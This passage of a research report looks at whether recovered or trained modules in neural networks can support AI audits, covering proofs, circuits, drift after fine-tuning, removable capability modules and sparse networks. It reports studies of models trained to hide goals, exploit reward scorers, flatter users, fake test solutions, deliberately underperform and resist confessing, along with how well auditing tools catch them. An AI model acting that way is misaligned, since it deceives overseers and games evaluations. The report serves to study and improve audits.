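- It always chooses the right quotation mark.
- Irrelevant differences between prompts don't affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least some prompts.
- Small changes to the final activations never alter its choice.

Anyone could check the first property by running the circuit 1,280 times. The proof is more valuable for the last property, which covers infinitely many possible changes. Somani gives a counterexample from outside the 1,280 prompts, so the results don't extend to quotations in general.

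In an earlier experiment on a much smaller model, Somani installed the programs and retrained the model, which recovered its performance by routing information around them. A proof about the programs would then have shown very little about what the model did. For the larger model, Somani trained only the weights that have no effect when the programs are switched off, and froze the rest. Training therefore couldn't create a new bypass, though one might already have existed. This is a partial version of what aircraft engineers do, since it makes one kind of interference impossible instead of checking for it afterwards.

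Closing brackets, a closely related task, did not go as well. It takes the same steps with different symbols, but the only circuit that was always right kept all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale, researchers have to build what they want to verify. That may be good advice for developers, but auditors usually have to assess models that others have already built.

### Whether smaller modules are cheaper to verify

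Much of the appeal of component-wise verification is that small modules should take less work to verify. The number of cases a verifier has to check can double with every neuron, so verifying modules separately could save as much work as it would for the system with forty inputs in the first section.

Lee and colleagues' SAVED method splits classifiers into one module per class. They expect the computation needed for verification to depend on the size of the modules instead of the whole model, but they report no verification times and leave testing this to future work.

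Class modules compete, which could limit the reduction in work, because an engineer can't prove much about the final answer from one module alone. To prove that the combined model never chooses class 3 for certain inputs, the engineer has to show that some other module always scores higher. This is easy if module 3 never scores above 2 and module 5 never scores below 2.5 on those inputs. If their ranges overlap, the engineer may have to analyse the modules together, which brings back many of the cases.

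The proof would also apply only to the modules, not to the original network. Lee and colleagues let the two disagree on some inputs near the decision boundary, but the assume-guarantee rule allows no exceptions. An engineer could solve the problem by deploying the modules instead, but would then have to check that they perform well enough.

### The gap between these proofs and deployed models

The networks in the most complete proofs are tiny. The digit classifier that Hadad and colleagues used has 10,479 parameters, and each transformer that Gross and colleagues studied has about 8,300. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has roughly 760,000 times as many parameters as the digit classifier. Tan and colleagues note that both methods work only on small models for now, because verification and proof techniques are hard to scale to modern transformers. The proofs for models the size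 of GPT-2 cover single layers, very small changes to a prompt, or a circuit that the researcher rebuilt.

Faster verifiers and AI systems that are good at writing proofs could close much of this gap, but they can't prove false claims. If some rare input lets one module influence another, no prover can show that the modules are separate. Developers may therefore have to train models for which the claims they want to prove are true.

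Stating what to prove is a harder problem. A verifier needs a precise description of the permitted inputs and the unsafe outputs. "The output exceeds 3.5" and "the closing quotation mark doesn't match the opening one" are both precise. "The model deceives someone" is imprecise because it depends on what is true, what the model represents as true, and what the reader will conclude.

One possible substitute, "the model never asserts a sentence that its own truth neurons mark as false", is imperfect because the truth neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found can be wrong and account for only about half of a model's preference for the correct verdict. The rule would also forbid fiction and allow statements that are true but misleading.

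Even a good definition of deception might be impossible to divide among modules. Suppose one module retrieves facts about a used car, another selects which facts to mention, and a third turns them into sentences. All three could meet a contract that allows only true statements, and the model could still write an advertisement that leaves out the faulty brakes. Leveson's objection applies here too, because every part works as specified. The auditor could add a contract that forbids the second module from leaving out anything important, but verifying it would require a precise definition of "important".

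## What recovered modules can contribute to an audit without proof

Some audit tasks don't require a complete interface. An auditor can use a rough map of a network's modules to choose which inputs to try, explain a known failure, check an edit for side effects, and decide what to retest after an update. The auditor then runs the whole model, so a mistake in the map usually wastes time rather than leading directly to a false claim. Engineers use recovered software architectures in much the same way.

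### Choosing where to test

The best example comes from a network trained to be easy to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They studied the circuit that determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head tests whether that average is high enough to suggest a nested list.

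Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets whenever open brackets make up more than 15% of the text. In a nested list with 2 open brackets among 8 tokens, the share is 25%, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the share falls to 5% and the model closes only one. Extra open brackets in a comment above a simple list would raise the share and make the model write two closing brackets when it needs one. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of input, and both caused the expected mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

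A tester who hadn't seen the circuit would have had little reason to vary the length of the list. The circuit was useful even though its description was incomplete. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Those gaps would invalidate a claim about the circuit's interface, but the prediction depended only on the main mechanism being right.

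Although the tasks were tiny and Gao and colleagues picked circuits that looked simple, each circuit still took a researcher about a day. An auditor should also use such a map only to add tests. Dropping a test because the map shows no path is risky, since the test might have found a path that the map misses.

### Explaining a failure and checking a repair

An auditor can check an explanation against a known failure. If a module causes the failure, correcting its activity should remove the failure without changing other answers. In the bracket example, the errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the one channel that carries the average. But many explanations can fit the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues showed, so a good explanation should also predict unseen failures.

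Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to do this for ordinary models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

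After an edit, a map can list the other tasks that use the edited parts, and the auditor can test those first. The list's length depends on the size of the parts. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six tasks. With one search method, any two tasks' circuits in the Gemma-2 models shared 62% to 100% of their attention heads and neuron layers, so the map would list every task for retesting. Circuits made of single neurons would give a shorter but less consistent list, because they overlapped by at most 19%, except for the circuits for two similar sets of exam questions.

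A much larger edit shows why behavioural tests are still needed to settle the question. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved hazardous knowledge into new experts in three mixture-of-experts models and then deleted those experts. Their method, REX, also lightly scrubs the rest of the model. In the biology versions, scores on MMLU, a broad exam, fell somewhat. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the exam but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall, which is roughly what one would hope for.

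Across 48 comparisons of general ability with and without the experts, the median change was only 0.6 percentage points. But deleting the cybersecurity experts from Gemma 4 cut its score on school mathematics problems from 63.1% to 53.6%. An auditor who looked only at the median, or expected side effects only in related subjects, would have missed this drop. The gap shrank to 2.2 points after further training.

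### Whether modules survive an update

Programs drift from their documented architecture as developers patch them. Engineers can track the drift because the version history lists every changed file and the dependency graph shows what uses those files. They can also rerun a reflexion model, as the engineer working on Excel did. Fine-tuning a network can change every weight slightly, which leaves an auditor no unchanged parts to exclude from review.

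Existing circuits often keep working after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified a circuit of attention heads that the language model Llama-7B uses to track objects in a text, and found that the same heads still did this well in fine-tuned versions. In two of the versions, however, the circuit needed additional heads to match the full model's performance. The circuits recovered from those versions had 175 heads and roughly contained the old circuit.

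Individual neurons seem to last less well. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected 200 neurons for each of three tasks, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant:

| Task | Neurons kept, Llama-3.2-1B | Neurons kept, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | 17 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Capital cities | 29 of 200 | 58 of 200 |
| Matching verbs to subjects | 39 of 200 | 24 of 200 |

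Most of the neurons were in similar layers before and after, so a coarse map would have looked stable even though its contents changed. The overlap is still far above chance, which would give fewer than two shared neurons in the Llama model. Turning a raw model into an assistant is also a bigger change than most updates.

Some of this turnover may be noise, since circuit search tools such as ARC can give different results on each run. Before attributing the turnover to an update, an auditor should run the search twice on the old model and see how much the results differ.

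Searching for a new circuit after a model changes can also hide drift if the auditor checks only how well the circuit reproduces the model's performance. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) searched for new circuits at ten checkpoints while a model learned five kinds of mathematics problem. On most tasks, the circuits reproduced more than 80% of the model's performance throughout, even as their nodes and edges changed.

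An auditor should probably treat the old map as a hypothesis about the updated model. The auditor repeats the old boundary tests, then searches for additions, because an updated model can keep its old refusal module and gain a path around it. Comparing activations before and after the update can suggest which topics to test. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that simple tools can reveal what a narrow fine-tuning run was about. An update that covers many subjects may leave less obvious traces.

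### What audits with internal tools have found

The best-known test of tools that examine a model's internals is an exercise Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, and between them they used sparse autoencoder features, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, failed. Access to the weights and data clearly helped, but with so few teams and so many tools, nobody can say how much of the success came from looking inside the network.

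A larger comparison followed in 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool:

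| Extra tool | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Automated completion of raw text | Control over the prompt format | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of what a user might write | Control over the prompt format | 53.2% |
| Automated openings that the model must continue | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

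The three best tools need no access to the network's internals, although they need more control than most chat products offer. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

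Sparse autoencoder features helped the agent in one case. It identified a model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, because the features pointed it towards questions about AI policy. Automated openings, however, found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts. Another model secretly invented solutions to pass programming tests. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent failed to see what they meant.

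These tools read single features, directions or activations, mostly at one layer. None used modules, so the results can't show whether a map of modules would help. But a tool based on modules would have to beat 58%, and dividing a network into modules takes much more work than reading features at a single layer. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to make better use of their tools.

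Behavioural tests have limits too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which auditors without internal access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Shone and Dunlap also found neurons useful for uncovering hidden behaviours. It seems sensible to use both behavioural and internal tools, starting with the behavioural ones because they need fewer resources.

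With any of these methods, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2%, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Real audits are harder still, because nobody can check the auditor's ten guesses against a known answer.

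### Networks trained to keep a capability in one place

An auditor can also ask the developer to train a network whose modules are known from the start. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by letting chosen data update only a chosen region of the network during training. If all the text about viruses updates one region, deleting that region should remove most of what the model learned from that text. Unlike the clusterability reward that Golechha and colleagues used, gradient routing lets the developer decide what each region is for.

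Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside one attention head and 64 neurons in each block of a 254-million-parameter model for biology. This slowed learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%. After they deleted the biology parts, restoring the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained without data on biology or related subjects. For a model that had only been through unlearning, which adjusts existing weights to suppress knowledge, it took 50 steps.

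The method also works when some labels are missing. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than one million Spanish tokens, because the region that starts to specialise in Spanish also absorbs most of the unlabelled Spanish.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave models a separate removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. One training run produces every combination of the four modules and takes about the same computation as training an ordinary model. They tested this method, GRAM, on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and removing a module worked about as well as leaving its subject out of the training data.

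A model can still have some ability in a subject after its module for that subject is removed. In a small test, a model without its module for stories about deadlines predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61% of its training. A model that had never seen such stories matched the ordinary model at 65% of its training, so most of what remained was general knowledge of language and stories. Roland and colleagues also note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, even though they fall further behind an ordinary model of the same size. This remaining ability matters if the audit is about whether a model can do something dangerous at all.

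Nobody has tested whether GRAM's modules survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

REX is the largest test so far, with models of up to about 35 billion parameters, and it starts from existing models. Jin and colleagues measured hazardous biology knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2%, and REX reduced this to 32.4%. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions then raised the score to 42.8%. With a strong unlearning method in place of REX, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after fine-tuning. Deleting the same number of ordinary experts from another model, Intern-S2, hardly changed its score, so the choice of experts matters.

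An auditor should still read these results carefully, for several reasons:

- Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the hazardous experts in place and deleted them afterwards. Those experts could absorb new hazardous knowledge. Someone who downloads the public model and fine-tunes it has no such experts, so these figures don't show how much that person could restore.
- The experts never held everything. In Intern-S2, deleting them lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the scrubbing then took it down to 29.6%. After fine-tuning it was back at 55.0%.
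- The paper's abstract reports that deleting the experts changes Qwen3.5's MMLU score by less than 3 points. Compared with the original model, the whole procedure costs 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%.

Training of this kind gives an auditor a module with a known location and a stated job, which no recovery method can guarantee. It doesn't give the module a known interface, because the module still writes to the same residual stream as the rest of the network. An auditor should therefore ask for the model with the module removed, the results of deleting random parts of the same size, and a record of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability.

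### Networks with few connections

Weight-sparse networks come closer to having an interface that someone could list. In the sparsest ones that Gao and colleagues trained, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Replacing every activation outside a circuit with its average preserved performance on the circuit's task, and deleting the circuit ruined that performance.

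The circuit that closes quotations has four main components with 41 connections to the rest of the network, and it uses nine of those connections. An auditor could examine the other 32 by hand. This would be impractical in a dense model, where one neuron can have thousands of connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights have a clear meaning on their own, far more than in dense models.

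A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limit. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used larger models, with about 416 million weights in total, but set at most 90% of them to zero.

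| Method | Largest model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biology in set-aside parts | 254 million parameters | 5–6% more computation for the same general ability |
| GRAM | 5 billion | Little or no extra training computation, and slightly weaker general performance |
| REX | About 35 billion | Up to about 6 points on a broad exam |
| Weight-sparse training | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the computation |

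Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to match a large dense one only on a narrow topic, such as deception or refusal. The compute required might be manageable, but the auditor would be studying a second network and would have to show that the dense model works the same way.

### What auditors must check now

This question has become practical. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have internal safety teams by the same date and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for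 the auditors to finish.

None of these commitments requires evidence about a model's internal structure. One aim of the controls is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Limits enforced by separate software are much better evidence of this than a map of modules. Nothing in the commitments corresponds to freedom from interference in ISO 26262.

Proposals for AI audits focus on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of assurance and the kinds of access an auditor might have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only "limited" assurance, not the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Full access to the most sensitive technical information lets an auditor make claims about the model itself but increases the risk of leaks. Testing modules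 requires the weights or something close to them, so an auditor has to negotiate that access before the work starts.

Until a standard settles how much internal evidence can support, these limits seem reasonable:

| Evidence | Strongest claim an audit report may rest on it |
|---|---|
| A division with a good coupling score | The graph divides more neatly than shuffled copies of it |
| Neurons or features that are active on a topic | This is a sensible place to start testing the topic |
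| A failure that a circuit predicted and the full model then showed | The model fails on inputs of this kind |
| Ablations that damage task A and spare task B, and the reverse | On the tested inputs, the two tasks depend on different parts |
| Swapped activations that leave the answer unchanged | On the tested inputs, the answer did not depend on the information that the swaps changed |
| Old boundary tests that still pass after an update | The old module still works on the tested inputs, though new paths may exist |
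| A search for hidden behaviour that finds nothing | Tools with a known success rate on planted behaviours found none here |
| A capability trained into a removable module | Without the module, the model scores this much lower, and a stated amount of fine-tuning restores this much |
| A proof about a module | The property holds for every input in the stated range, and for the whole system only if the interface is complete |
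| A limit enforced by separate software | The limit holds whatever the model does, as long as the model has no other route |
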